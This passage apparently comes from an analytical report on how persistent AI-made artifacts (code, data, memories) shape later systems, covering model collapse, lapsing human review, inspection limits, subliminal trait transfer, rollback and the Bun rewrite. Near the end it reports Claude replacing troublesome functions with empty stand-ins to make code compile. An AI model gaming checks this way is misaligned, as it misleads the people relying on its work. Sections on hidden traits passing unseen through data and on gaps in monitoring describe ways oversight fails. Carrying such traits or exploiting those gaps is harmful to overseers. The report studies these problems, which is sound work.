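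In the latest version, 22.7% of the introduced problems remained. The share was 21.3% for problems less than three months old and 22.8% for problems more than nine months old. These are different groups of problems, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that maintainers fix most problems early or not at all. This matches the earlier finding that code that survives its first months tends to stay.

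The number of surviving problems rose from a few hundred in early 2025 to more than 100,000 in February 2026. Most of that rise must reflect how quickly developers took up these assistants. Even if people always removed the same proportion of problems, the number left would grow with the amount of code. The study doesn't compare these commits with human ones. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the problems by hand and found that about one in seven was a false alarm. The study also can't detect a flaw like the payroll rounding, which breaks no general rule of programming.

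Some AI-written code never gets far enough to cause trouble. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and compared those who took up AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. Using every kind of tool, up to agents that work alone, increased commits by 180%, but projects by only 50% and releases by 30%. New apps became more common in the main app stores, but downloads and user reviews didn't rise to match, Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*.

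Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the human work of reviewing, testing and releasing software, which AI has sped up less. They measured quality only indirectly, through ratings and downloads, so their figures don't show that flaws are holding developers back. Still, these human steps are keeping some of the output from reaching users. With 2.8 times the commits and 1.3 times the releases, each release also has about 2.2 times as many commits behind it, and somebody has to maintain the resulting software.

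### When outputs become training data

An output can also affect later services without anyone building on it directly. If the firm publishes its payroll script, a company may train the next coding model on it. The rounding could then appear at firms that have never seen the script. This concern applies to code as well as to prose and pictures. *SynthSentry* (2026), a study of how to detect AI-generated training data, cites earlier findings that code models get worse when they train repeatedly on their own output.

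Researchers call this decline model collapse. Shumailov and colleagues popularized the idea in a 2024 *Nature* paper. They studied successive models, each trained only on the output of the one before. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) lists the three sources of error they identified: a finite sample misses part of what it was drawn from, a model may be unable to represent the true pattern, and training may fail to find the best version the model can represent.

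Rare cases are especially likely to be lost. Suppose that one payroll script in a hundred correctly handles people who work past midnight when the clocks change. A sample of a hundred scripts has a 37% chance of containing none like it. If the next model is trained only on that sample, it and its successors will probably never write such a script. Common cases last much longer, so average performance can look fine while the exceptions disappear.

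*Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) argues that the evidence for a general disaster was weaker than the publicity suggested. When Shumailov and colleagues retrained a small language model on its own text, its error on real text rose at first, then fell somewhat and settled at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. Later models also began to produce text that the first model would never have written. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight different definitions of "model collapse" in 28 papers, and results that counted as collapse under one definition didn't under another. They also consider it unrealistic to assume that developers throw away all their old data each time they retrain.

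### Replacing data or keeping it

Keeping old training data instead of discarding it makes a large difference, even in a simple case. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) analyses linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of inputs. The first model learns its weights from real data. It then labels a new batch of the same size, with some random noise, for training the next model. Dohmatob and colleagues had already shown that if each batch replaces the last, the error is proportional to the number of generations. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved that if every batch is kept, the error never exceeds a fixed multiple of the first model's.

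The reason is fairly easy to follow. Let *w*ᵢ be the weights of model *i*. Fitting a model to batch *i* alone would give *w*ᵢ₋₁ + *e*ᵢ, the previous model's weights plus a fresh random error. Under replacement, those are simply the new weights, so the errors build up one after another:

*w*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ₋₁ + *e*ᵢ

If the data accumulate, batch *i* is only one of *i* batches of equal size. The other *i* − 1 batches together give the old weights *w*ᵢ₋₁, so averaging them all gives

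*w*ᵢ = ((*i* − 1)*w*ᵢ₋₁ + *w*ᵢ₋₁ + *e*ᵢ)/*i* = *w*ᵢ₋₁ + *e*ᵢ/*i*

The tenth batch therefore moves the model only a tenth as far as it would under replacement. The theorem concerns squared error, so each new error contributes 1/*i*² as much. If the first model's expected squared error is 1, the error after *n* generations is

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²

This sum stays below 2 however many terms are added, because each term after the first is smaller than 1/(*i* − 1) − 1/*i*, and those differences add up to less than 1. Its limit is π²/6, or about 1.645.

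After ten generations, the squared error is 10 times the first model's if each batch replaces the last, and about 1.55 times if the data accumulate. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also discuss a case in between, where developers discard the old data but generate a larger batch each time, so the training set grows as fast as it would under accumulation. The error then grows as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, very slowly but without limit.

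| Generations | New batch replaces old data | Larger new batch replaces old data | All data kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |

Their experiments mostly supported this. They trained small language models on simple children's stories, and the models got worse over the generations when new stories replaced old ones but not when the stories accumulated. A model that generates molecular structures behaved similarly. One that generates faces still got slowly worse when data accumulated, losing details such as glasses. The language models had at most 125 million parameters, and the "real" stories were written by earlier GPT models, so this is only modest evidence about today's systems.

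Whether a squared error of 1.55 counts as avoiding collapse depends on the comparison. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines collapse as doing much worse than a model trained on the same amount of natural data. Ten batches of real data would have reduced the squared error to about 0.1, so the tenth model in the regression example has about fifteen times the error it would have had with real data, although only 55% more than the first model. The nine generated batches added no new information and a limited amount of error.

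### How far the reassurance extends

Later work has shown that keeping old data isn't always enough, but *When Models Don't Collapse* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2025) proves that it can be for maximum likelihood estimation. This method, which underlies much of machine learning, chooses the model that makes the observed data most probable. Given certain smoothness conditions and large enough batches, every model in the series probably stays close to the truth, even as the share of real data shrinks toward zero. The batches need to grow only very slowly with the number of generations.

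They also constructed cases without those conditions. In one, the second model has a substantial chance of being bad, even though the first is excellent and all the real data are still in the training set. These examples are artificial, and Barzilai and Shamir think neural networks mostly meet their conditions, at least approximately. But the examples show that accumulation is not guaranteed to prevent collapse.

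Two studies from 2026 also report mixed results. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* notes that a small share of generated data has done serious harm in some settings but was harmless or even useful in others. According to *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data*, stability depends on how good the first model is, how much real data developers keep, and how the training set grows.

The regression example also assumes that each generation makes a new random error, so the errors partly cancel. This assumption matters more for the payroll script. Suppose instead that each generated batch is off by the same amount *b* in the same direction, as might happen if every model tended to round down. Under replacement, the tenth model is off by 9*b*. With accumulation, it is off by *b*(1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10), or about 1.9*b*. That is much better, but the sum grows without limit as generations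 are added, so keeping all the old data slows a shared bias without stopping it. In *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models*, an error of this kind, caused by cutting a long calculation short rather than by chance, was enough by itself to make the models drift steadily away from the real data.

New real data can stop the drift. If a fraction *α* of each batch is real and each batch replaces the last, the bias settles at *b*(1 − *α*)/*α*. That is 9*b* when a tenth of the data is real, *b* when half is, and about 0.11*b* when nine-tenths is. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a simulation, where the output stayed stable with 90% fresh data. For coding models, though, "real" data would have to be code that doesn't share the bias. If AI systems write three-quarters of new code and people copy much of the rest from existing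 programs, developers may find it hard to collect enough.

Developers can filter the data they find. They can run generated code and discard what fails, which makes code easier to check than essays or pictures. Barzilai and Shamir cite several results showing that even a little feedback from the truth greatly reduces the risk of collapse. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* mentions work in which biased selection instead made collapse faster. The payroll script runs without errors and its totals look right, so a filter that relied on those tests would keep it and might well throw out a script that stopped to ask a clerk.

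## Can people inspect what has accumulated?

The payroll script's rounding went unnoticed for ten years, although it was one line in a file that the firm could have opened at any time. This begins to answer the objection. If services influence the future mainly through what they leave behind, they do so mainly through files. People can read a file, compare it with last year's version, run it on test cases and log which programs use it. They can do much less to inspect the internal state of a neural network.

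The reply is stronger when services have no memory of one another. An AGI agent could keep a ten-year plan in its internal state, and people would have to guess the plan from the agent's behaviour. A series of services without shared memory can follow such a plan only if one of them writes it down where later ones will find it. Carlini could have read every note that his compiler sessions left for one another. On this view, people can supervise persistent artifacts better than any other part of a services economy.

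### Transparent systems with opaque parts

Much of the theory behind this reply comes from Drexler. He expects neural networks to stay hard to understand, but argues that people can still understand a system built from them if they control what goes into and comes out of each component. Information missing from a network's inputs, in training and in use, will also be missing from its outputs, except for what the network can infer. Inference has limits, since no system could work out the text of a Wikipedia article from physics alone. The same limit applies between components, because a component can't pass on information it never had, even if it communicates in a private code.

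Knowing what each part is for also helps. If developers give a service access to an efficient physics simulator, optimisation will tend to stop it from developing its own. It will call the outside simulator instead, and the calls will appear in a log. Drexler suggests monitoring such calls, which wouldn't require anyone to understand how the services work internally. A system that organises food production has good reason to use services for cooking and delivery, but a request to one that synthesises neurotoxins could trigger a warning.

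Drexler wants people to look at the boundaries between services. Persistent artifacts, such as a file that one service writes and another reads, lie on those boundaries. The firm can examine the script it received without knowing how the coding service works internally.

He also describes a way to examine content that people can't interpret. Developers can train a second network to extract a particular kind of information from it, and if the network succeeds, the information must be there. He limits this to content that is "not adversarially opaque", and the limit matters. The loan summaries in the MONA experiment were in plain English, yet their tone signalled nationality. A network trained to guess nationality from the summaries would probably have exposed this, but only if somebody had thought to test for it. If such a network finds nothing, the information may still be there, because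 the network may not be good enough to detect it.

### Four meanings of "inspectable"

Suppose the firm's full payroll system has grown to 100,000 lines, the length of the compiler that Carlini's sessions wrote. The firm has the whole repository, so the system is accessible, but some files may still be unreadable, meaning that anyone at the firm can open them but will learn almost nothing from them. Programmers often distribute code in a compressed form without meaningful names, and a service might have replaced the rule for flagging odd timesheets with a small neural network.

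Even if every line were readable, with sensible names and comments, one person reviewing an assumed 300 lines an hour would need 333 hours to read the code. At four hours of reading a day, that is 83 working days, or about four months. The compiler sessions wrote that much in two weeks, so keeping up would take more than eight such readers. They would read only the finished code, not the drafts that later sessions replaced.

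A person can read code without understanding why it was written that way. They can see that one line rounds overtime down to the nearest quarter of an hour and still not know whether the law requires this, the pension provider's file format depends on it, or nobody ever decided it. The explanation may be in another file, or it may not exist.

Finally, somebody may understand the code but never check it. The payroll manager knows the overtime rules and could spot the error within a minute of opening the file, but the totals look right, so she has no reason to open it. Software specialists can also stop looking. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

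Inspectability answers the objection only if people actually check. If nobody does, a script may underpay people for years before a clerk complains. Access still helps at that point, because the firm can find the line responsible, see when it first appeared and work out what it owes.

### Does human review keep up?

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged (accepted) pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, the average number of pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.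 By then, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work.

One could conclude that review kept up. The share of pull requests that the company merged fell only from 91% to 85%, which the researchers call essentially flat, and the share that reversed an earlier change declined slightly. After submitting an AI-written change, a developer was more likely to submit a bug fix to the same repository within a week, but also more likely to submit a new feature, by about the same amount. This suggests that developers were busier rather than that their code was worse. AI-written changes also received about 9% more human comments than other changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month.

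The figures for the company as a whole look much less reassuring.

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a comment written by a person | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times. Rough estimates from combining these figures suggest that people did more careful reviewing than before, with about two-thirds more changes receiving a written human comment, but that the number no person reviewed at all rose about ninefold.

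He and colleagues conclude that the company kept pace by routing work around human review rather than by reviewing faster. Changes that received a substantive human review still took longer to finish in 2026 than before the surge. The researchers treat the stable merge and reversal rates as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that these rates miss many defects and reveal little about how easy the code will be to maintain. Both conclusions are partly right, because failures that people noticed quickly did not become much more common, but people looked at a smaller share of the code. The smaller share matters more for lasting influence because someone has to notice a change like the payroll rounding before they can reverse it.

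This was one company, with an unlimited budget for AI tools and an unusual enthusiasm for them. Evidence from open-source projects is similar but less clear. Bodkin and colleagues examined pull requests from 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. Among requests without detectable AI use, about 80% still received a formal human review in 2026, much as in early 2024. But by June 2026, the number of comments reviewers wrote per line had fallen to 46% of its early-2024 level for these requests and to 36% for requests with detectable AI use. Bodkin and colleagues interpret this as a sign of reduced attention, but reviewers may also have had less to say because the code was cleaner or AI reviewers had already commented.

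*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests that people wrote with AI in the open-source projects it studied closed without explicit review. Contributors who did not own the code they were changing got these requests through faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. By contrast, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that requests from four of five coding agents drew more comments on average than human requests, even though projects merged them faster. That study counted comments per request, so the number of comments per line could still be falling.

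### Checking without reading everything

People usually test the software they rely on rather than read every line of it. This suits AI services, which can write and run thousands of tests with little effort. Suppose the firm picks 1,000 of the script's 48,000 payslips at random, recalculates each one by hand and finds no errors. It can then be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of all the payslips are wrong, which still allows for up to about 144 bad ones. This only works if the hand calculations are correct. If a service supplies the expected answers and makes the same mistake as the script, such as rounding overtime down, the tests will pass despite the error. Tests also miss errors in cases they don't include, such as a leap-year rule that never applied in the sampled months.

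AI reviewers can read everything without tiring. By the end of the study, they were reviewing 84% of pull requests at He and colleagues' company. Two reviewers that each catch 90% of flaws would together miss only 1% if their mistakes were independent. If the second caught just half of what the first missed, 5% would get through. Models tend to make the same mistakes, so 5% is probably the closer estimate for two reviewers from the same developer. He and colleagues note that researchers have only begun to evaluate automated reviewers. Somebody also has to decide what the reviewers should look for, and one instructed to find crashes and security holes may not check a rounding rule.

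A machine-checked proof gives the strongest guarantee. In a proof assistant such as Lean, the author writes a claim and its proof in a formal language, and a small, well-studied program checks that every step follows from the rules. A person who trusts this program needs to read only the claim and the definitions it uses, however long the proof is and whatever wrote it. If ten lines were enough to specify each of the payroll system's 600 features, a person could read the specification in 20 hours instead of 333.

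All the difficulty then moves into those lines. Let *w* be the minutes of overtime that someone worked in a month and *p* the minutes the firm pays for. A manager might specify that nobody gets paid for time they didn't work and nobody loses a quarter of an hour or more:

0 ≤ *w* − *p* < 15

This requirement looks sensible, and a service could prove that the original script meets it for every possible timesheet. Even with that proof, each staff member would still lose about seven minutes a month. The script would fail if the manager had required *p* = *w*, but a proof assistant can't determine which of the two requirements she should choose, or whether the time clock recorded *w* correctly.

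Mathematicians face the same problem when they formalise a theorem, since somebody has to confirm that the formal statement means what the paper claims. If they formalise only part of an argument, people have to check the rest by reading it. Mathematics is the easier case, because a theorem usually has an agreed statement before anyone proves it, while much software has no agreed specification before anyone writes it. A requirement that clerks find a screen easy to use, for example, would be hard to state formally.

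Bodkin and colleagues propose checking whether people understand the work instead of checking the work itself. In their "comprehension audits", auditors choose a piece of AI research and development, study it, and then question the people responsible at short notice. Those questioned may use AI tools to find and display their work but not to answer the questions. If no one can explain an important part, any release that depends on it stops until someone can. When an expert on an important system leaves, the remaining team would have about two months to regain that knowledge before it could go on extending the system. This is a sensible rule for artifacts that remain after the people who understood them have left.

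The audits would be good at finding a widespread loss of understanding. If the responsible people don't understand a quarter of the work, 17 randomly chosen audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, because 0.75¹⁷ is less than 0.01. But they would probably miss a single bad rule. If one of the payroll system's 600 features is wrong, 17 random audits have about a 3% chance of selecting it. No AI company has tried the audits yet. Bodkin and colleagues designed them for the leading AI laboratories, which might be able to afford expert auditors, but a firm with 400 employees couldn't do this for its payroll.

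### When every part passes

These checks are easiest to apply to one component at a time. Drexler counts this as an advantage of services, because developers can test a component separately and reuse it once it has proved reliable. But components that behave well separately can still behave badly when combined.

*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) gives the example of an imaginary mental-health chatbot at a company. An employee writes that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds their recent messages about deadlines and late-night work, an outside service classifies the case as a crisis, and a language model writes a crisis response. Each component does roughly what its makers intended, but the company ends up with a formal report on an employee who may only have had a bad afternoon.

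In such a chain, each organisation usually sees only the components it manages. Publishing the language model's weights wouldn't solve this, since the database and the classifier could remain closed. The chain can also change from one use to the next, particularly when an AI agent chooses its own tools, so the combination an auditor examined may not be the one that runs later. Neumann and Singh call for audits of how the components interact, as well as of the components themselves. Their argument is conceptual and they don't test such an audit, but the problem is already known in ordinary software.

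Suppose one service writes the payroll script and, two years later, another writes a safety check that raises an alarm if average overtime pay changes by more than 5% from one month to the next. A reviewer could approve the check because it catches sudden errors. But the script rounds down every month, so the check compares one underpayment with another and raises no alarm. The firm may even take the lack of alarms as a sign that somebody is monitoring overtime pay.

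Drexler also recommends testing whole systems, so none of this refutes him. But testing a whole system requires someone who has access to all the parts and a reason to pay for the test. If the parts come from several companies over ten years, there may be no such person.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

All of these methods assume that a harmful influence is in what a file says or does. Subliminal learning, an effect that Cloud and colleagues described and named in 2025, breaks this assumption. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) explains the basic experiment. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves owls and then ask it to continue lists of random-looking numbers. They throw out any answer that contains anything except numbers. Then they train a "student", initially a copy of the same base model, on the remaining lists.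 The student often names the owl when asked for its favourite animal.

A person could read every list of numbers generated by the owl-preferring teacher model and find no mention of owls. The lists contain the preference only in the sense that training a closely related model on them makes that model more like the teacher. Cloud and colleagues gave a mathematical reason to expect this when both models start from the same weights, and found no transfer between models that started from different weights.

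Later work supports this condition but has found exceptions. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) trained models from the Qwen and OLMo families on numbers generated by each other and found no transfer in either direction. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested small models with many combinations of training settings and found some transfer between different models. They counted a run as a clear success if the student's preference was stronger than that of every comparison student trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference.

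| Teacher and student | Clear successes | Median increase among successes, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

The effect can therefore occur without a shared base model, but it is far stronger with one. This is a concern for a vendor that trains each version of its coding service on the previous version's output, because both versions may well come from the same base.

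Researchers also disagree about how fragile the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to LoRA, a method that saves compute by training a small add-on instead of the model's original weights. They found that the effect vanished when they trained all the weights, and that it depended heavily on the instructions at the start of the conversation. One student model mentioned wolves in 98% of its answers when the instructions matched those used in training, and in about 1% when the instructions named a different company's model.

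Feng and colleagues reject the claim that LoRA is responsible for the transfer, since training all the weights also transferred the preference once there were enough number lists. With 25,800 lists, a student with the smallest possible LoRA add-on named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, against 3% for a student whose weights were all trained, but the gap narrowed with more data. Tang and colleagues also saw transfer without LoRA. More distinct examples made the transfer stronger, which is worrying for a growing stock of outputs. Repeating a small set did not have the same effect.

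Inspection can sometimes work even here. Tang and colleagues generated new lists that copied only how often the teacher used each number, with everything else left to chance. In one family of small models, these lists still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer. An auditor could have noticed the difference by comparing these frequencies with an unbiased model's, but not by reading the lists. In another family, the new lists produced only 5% to 36%, so counting numbers would have missed most of the signal. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports subliminal learning in all eight new training tasks tested, along with a method that detects and prevents it without making the student worse at its task.

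These experiments transferred traits by training a model on the data, so they are not evidence that running the payroll script, or letting a service read it once, would do the same. A vendor can also examine the trained model instead of the data, but direct questions can miss a trait. Feng and colleagues found that many student models gave "Qwen", the name of their own model family, as their favourite animal, but then mentioned the teacher's animal in answers to everyday requests.

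## Can people still revise or remove it?

Suppose a clerk complains in the tenth year, and the payroll manager opens the script and finds the line that rounds overtime down. She can change it in a minute. This suggests a second reply to the objection, which is that people control whatever they can edit, even if nobody has been inspecting it. The script can't copy itself elsewhere or talk people out of switching it off, as an AGI agent with a reason to preserve itself might, so the firm could have ended the script's influence on any day of those ten years.

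The reply is right about the script, but "can edit" may refer to a technical ability or a practical one. People have the technical ability if they can change a file or restore an old version. They have the practical ability if they can do so without unacceptable effort or disruption once other things rely on the file. They can lose the practical ability even while the technical one remains fully intact.

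### Putting an old version back

Version control keeps every saved state of a project, with the date and author of each change. Rollback puts an earlier state back into use, and backups protect the whole store against loss. With these tools, the firm could restore its script as it stood on any day in the past ten years.

None of those versions would help, because even the first one rounded down. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026), a study of agents that build on their own earlier improvements, uses a rollback rule that covers this case. The rule selects an earlier program that passes the current checks, and pauses the system if none does. Pausing is sensible for an experimental agent, but if a firm paused its payroll, 400 people would be unpaid by the end of the month.

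If a sound early version exists, it may be a better starting point than the latest one. In the same study, repairs that started from the initial program recovered from shared failures better than repairs to the failed version, though the advantage varied with the system doing the editing. Later versions probably inherit hidden assumptions along with their improvements. Drexler similarly suggests that if development produces an opaque AI system that nobody trusts, researchers can return to an early checkpoint, which he assumes they kept, and run the development again with different data or objectives.

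Old versions are also worth keeping because checks on new ones are unreliable. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) examines agents that store what they learn in persistent artifacts, where one wrong update can affect many later decisions. Safeguards reduced harmful updates from 12.4% to 6.2%, but raised missed improvements from zero to 16.5%. The validation used to choose updates agreed with results on new episodes only about 56% of the time. The study recommends small edits, versioning, rollback, and better tests.

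Rollback restores files, but it doesn't reverse their effects. The firm owes its staff about 5,600 hours of pay. Some of those people have left, and the firm can calculate the debts only if the original time-clock records survive.

The correction can also cause other problems. For example, the safety check that a second service wrote raises an alarm if average overtime pay changes by more than 5% in a month. If people average two hours of overtime, the script has been paying them for about 113 of those 120 minutes. Paying them in full would raise overtime pay by 6%, so the corrected script would trigger the alarm, which the faulty one never did.

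### Lock-in

Lock-in occurs when replacing an artifact would take more money or effort than people are willing to spend, even if a better one exists. It often comes from increasing returns, where an artifact becomes more useful as more people use it.

Suppose firms can record overtime in quarter-hours or in exact minutes. Every firm rates minutes 3 points higher, but it also gives a format one point for each firm already using it, because a popular format has more tools and more people who understand it. Once quarter-hours are ahead by four firms, every new firm chooses them and the lead keeps growing. The first four firms may have kept whatever their coding service produced.

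Once a thousand firms use quarter-hours, a firm that switches alone loses almost a thousand points and gains 3. If they all switched together, each would gain 3 points and lose nothing. Any firm can edit the file that defines the format, but that wouldn't get the others to switch.

A single project can become locked in too. Bun, a toolkit for running and building JavaScript programs, is downloaded over 22 million times a month. Jarred Sumner began writing it in 2021 in Zig, a programming language in which programmers manage memory by hand. JavaScript manages memory automatically, and combining the two approaches kept causing memory leaks and crashes.

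A language that prevented most of these errors would have been better, but *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) estimates that rewriting Bun by hand would have taken three engineers about a year. They couldn't have added features or fixed bugs in the meantime. "We never would've done that," Sumner writes. The team had all the code, its full history and the people who wrote it, but still expected to keep fixing the same kinds of bug indefinitely.

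Rewrites also tend to overrun. In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely describes a typical rewrite estimated to take nine months. After nine months, about six months of work remain, because other programmers have kept adding features to the old version. If each round of catching up left two-thirds as much work as the round before, the project would take 9 + 6 + 4 + … = 27 months. Teams can avoid this by freezing the old version, but then its users have to wait for new features.

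### Tracing what came from it

The payroll manager at least knows where her script is. A vendor that discovers the rounding in its coding service has a harder problem, because correcting the service makes new scripts pay people in full but doesn't change the scripts already delivered. Editing a service's memory has the same limitation. Once a note about rounding has passed into a shared wiki page and from there into a program, deleting the original note changes neither the page nor the program.

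Chen and colleagues point out that to recover, people must then find everything copied or derived from the original. They may also misjudge the source of the problem. The survey cites a study in which a corrupted shared memory looked like a fault in the model. Someone who made that mistake might retrain the model and leave the corrupted memory in place.

For the payroll script, complete removal would involve at least four steps:

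1. Find the copies. A text search will find exact ones, but it may miss a version with renamed variables or a translation into another programming language. Old backups can also bring deleted copies back.
2. Find the derivatives. These include the holiday-pay calculator that someone built on the script, tests that expect rounded figures, and the page that describes rounding as normal. This step needs provenance, a record of which system made an artifact, from what inputs, and what was later derived from it.
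3. Decide which derivatives to keep. The holiday-pay calculator may take its hours directly from the time clock, in which case the rounding never reached it and deleting it would only cause more trouble.
4. Repair whatever depends on the faulty behaviour. The pension provider must be able to accept exact minutes before the script starts sending them, or somebody must write a converter.

The third step rules out simply deleting everything related to the script. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* applies a similar standard to agents. An agent that refuses all work doesn't count as repaired, because it must stop the unauthorised effects and still complete its permitted work.

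People can't easily tell when the search is finished. Suppose there are 20 copies and derivatives, and a search has an independent 95% chance of finding each one. The search has only a 36% chance of finding them all, and on average it misses one. A later service may then copy one that was missed. Chen and colleagues point out that one successful path is enough to prove that an attack works, whereas proof of recovery has to cover every relevant place where the influence could become active again.

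Most of the 683 papers they surveyed are about letting information in, retrieving it and containing local damage. They found little evidence on repairing descendants, or on whether a removed influence returns once agents start learning again. There is good reason to want this kind of repair, but not much evidence that anyone can do it reliably.

### Does revision become cheaper over time?

Better AI could reduce the work in all four steps. Whether an old artifact becomes easier to change also depends on how fast it gains dependents. Suppose a file format gains 36 dependents a year, and each initially takes two hours to change. If AI halves that time every year, the total time to change them all, found by multiplying the number of dependents by the hours each takes, is 36 × 1 = 36 hours after one year, 72 × ½ = 36 after two, and 108 × ¼ = 27 after three. The table compares this with three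 less favourable cases. All the numbers are invented.

| Years | 36 new dependents a year | Dependents double yearly | 36 a year, plus half an hour of human agreement each | 36 a year, but AI stops improving after year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 hours | 36 hours | 54 hours | 36 hours |
| 2 | 36 | 36 | 72 | 36 |
| 3 | 27 | 36 | 81 | 27 |
| 4 | 18 | 36 | 90 | 36 |
| 5 | 11 | 36 | 101 | 45 |

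If the number of dependents doubles every year while the work of changing each one halves, the total work never falls. Cheap services could easily produce growth like that for a while, since the improvements that make dependents quicker to change also make them quicker to build.

The case with human agreement seems the most realistic for anything that several organisations share. A service can rewrite the pension provider's import program in minutes, but someone at the provider still has to agree to the change and schedule it. If that takes half an hour per dependent and never gets faster, the total time keeps rising as dependents are added, even when the programming takes almost no time.

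### The Bun rewrite

Bun did escape its lock-in. Anthropic bought the project in December 2025, and in May 2026 Sumner used a pre-release version of the company's model Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun into Rust, a language whose compiler rejects many memory errors. Bun then had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. To limit the risk, he asked for a mechanical translation that changed Bun's behaviour as little as possible.

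He first spent three hours working out with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and saved the result as a guide. He tried the method on three of the 1,448 files before starting on the rest. At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy translated a piece, two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and a fourth corrected it. The reviewing copies saw the changes but not the translator's reasoning. The new code at first produced about 16,000 compiler errors. Once those were gone, the copies worked through the failing tests.

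After 11 days the full test suite passed on all six platforms, and Sumner merged the result. The computing would have cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, or about 31 cents per original line. Not counting later repairs, the work took roughly a hundredth of the engineers' time he had estimated for a rewrite by hand.

The project had unusual advantages. Its tests were in TypeScript, so the same tests could check both versions, and on one platform they made nearly 1.4 million separate checks. Gergely says repeating the project would require a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely robust test suite, and a willingness to spend a lot without knowing how well it will work. The firm with the payroll script probably lacks both the engineer and the test suite.

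Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, objects to Sumner's trust in the tests. Kelley created Zig, so he isn't a neutral judge, but he reasonably asks why, if the tests had missed so many bugs in the old code, they would catch those in a million new lines that nobody had reviewed. Part of the answer is that this time the tests only needed to show that the new code behaved like the old code in the cases they covered, which is easier than showing that the old code was right.

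Sumner read a lot of the code himself, so "nobody had reviewed" is also an overstatement. But he can't have read most of it before merging. At 300 lines an hour, day and night, he would have read about 8% of the added lines in 11 days.

The rewrite introduced 19 known regressions, all of which the team has fixed. By Sumner's count, it also fixed 128 older bugs. Willison (2026) found clear traces of the Rust version in his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Sumner reports that the tool had been using that version since June and that hardly anyone noticed.

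What survived the rewrite matters as much to the objection as the rewrite's speed. The team replaced all the Zig code, but the translation carried over at least one old mistake, an off-by-one error in the code that stores long filenames. The old version's limit of 8.4 million names was too high for the error to occur in practice. A placeholder in the new code lowered the limit to 270,272, and Bun crashed when large projects reached it.

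In another case, the old code had ignored a stray byte at the end of certain text and the new code crashed on it, so the team made the new code ignore it too. A faithful translation of the payroll script would likewise keep the rounding, and tests based on old payslips would fail any version that paid people correctly. So replacing an artifact doesn't necessarily end its influence.

The rewrite also mostly preserved Bun's outward behaviour, so the programs that relied on it didn't have to change. Mitchell Hashimoto, a software engineer whom Willison quotes, concluded from the project that "Programming languages used to be LOCK IN, and they're increasingly not so." That seems fair for languages, because a team can change the language its program is written in without asking anyone. But the thousand firms that share an overtime format would still have to agree with one another to change it.

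### Is revision by AI still revision by people?

Sumner wrote little of the Rust code, but it still makes sense to say that he revised Bun. He chose the language and the method, decided when to merge, and could have thrown the result away. When he asked Claude to get the code to compile, Claude began replacing troublesome functions with empty stand-ins. He noticed and changed the instructions.

If the firm instead set the coding service to start on a trigger and install its own patches, the script might change every month without a person revising it. An editable script allows people to control its revisions but doesn't ensure that they do. They control a revision if they decide what it should achieve and would notice if it failed, even if they don't write the code themselves.

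Drexler expects people to keep making the most important decisions. Competition will push them to let AI control missile guidance or financial trading, where speed is critical. But long-term strategy depends more on quality than on speed, and he argues that a system able to make excellent decisions could also suggest excellent options for people to choose from. Choosing need not be slow, and the chosen strategy can include fast automatic responses. For example, people have revised American nuclear strategy over decades, and it provides for an immediate counterstrike.

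He therefore expects senior people to keep their authority unless someone forces them out. Without high confidence in the AI's choices, handing over ever more important decisions would bring growing risks and shrinking benefits. He also says that people normally keep revising long-term strategies, so adopting one need not commit them to it for long. That is less true once other things come to depend on the strategy. For example, a firm may adopt quarter-hours provisionally and find five years later that too much depends on them to change.

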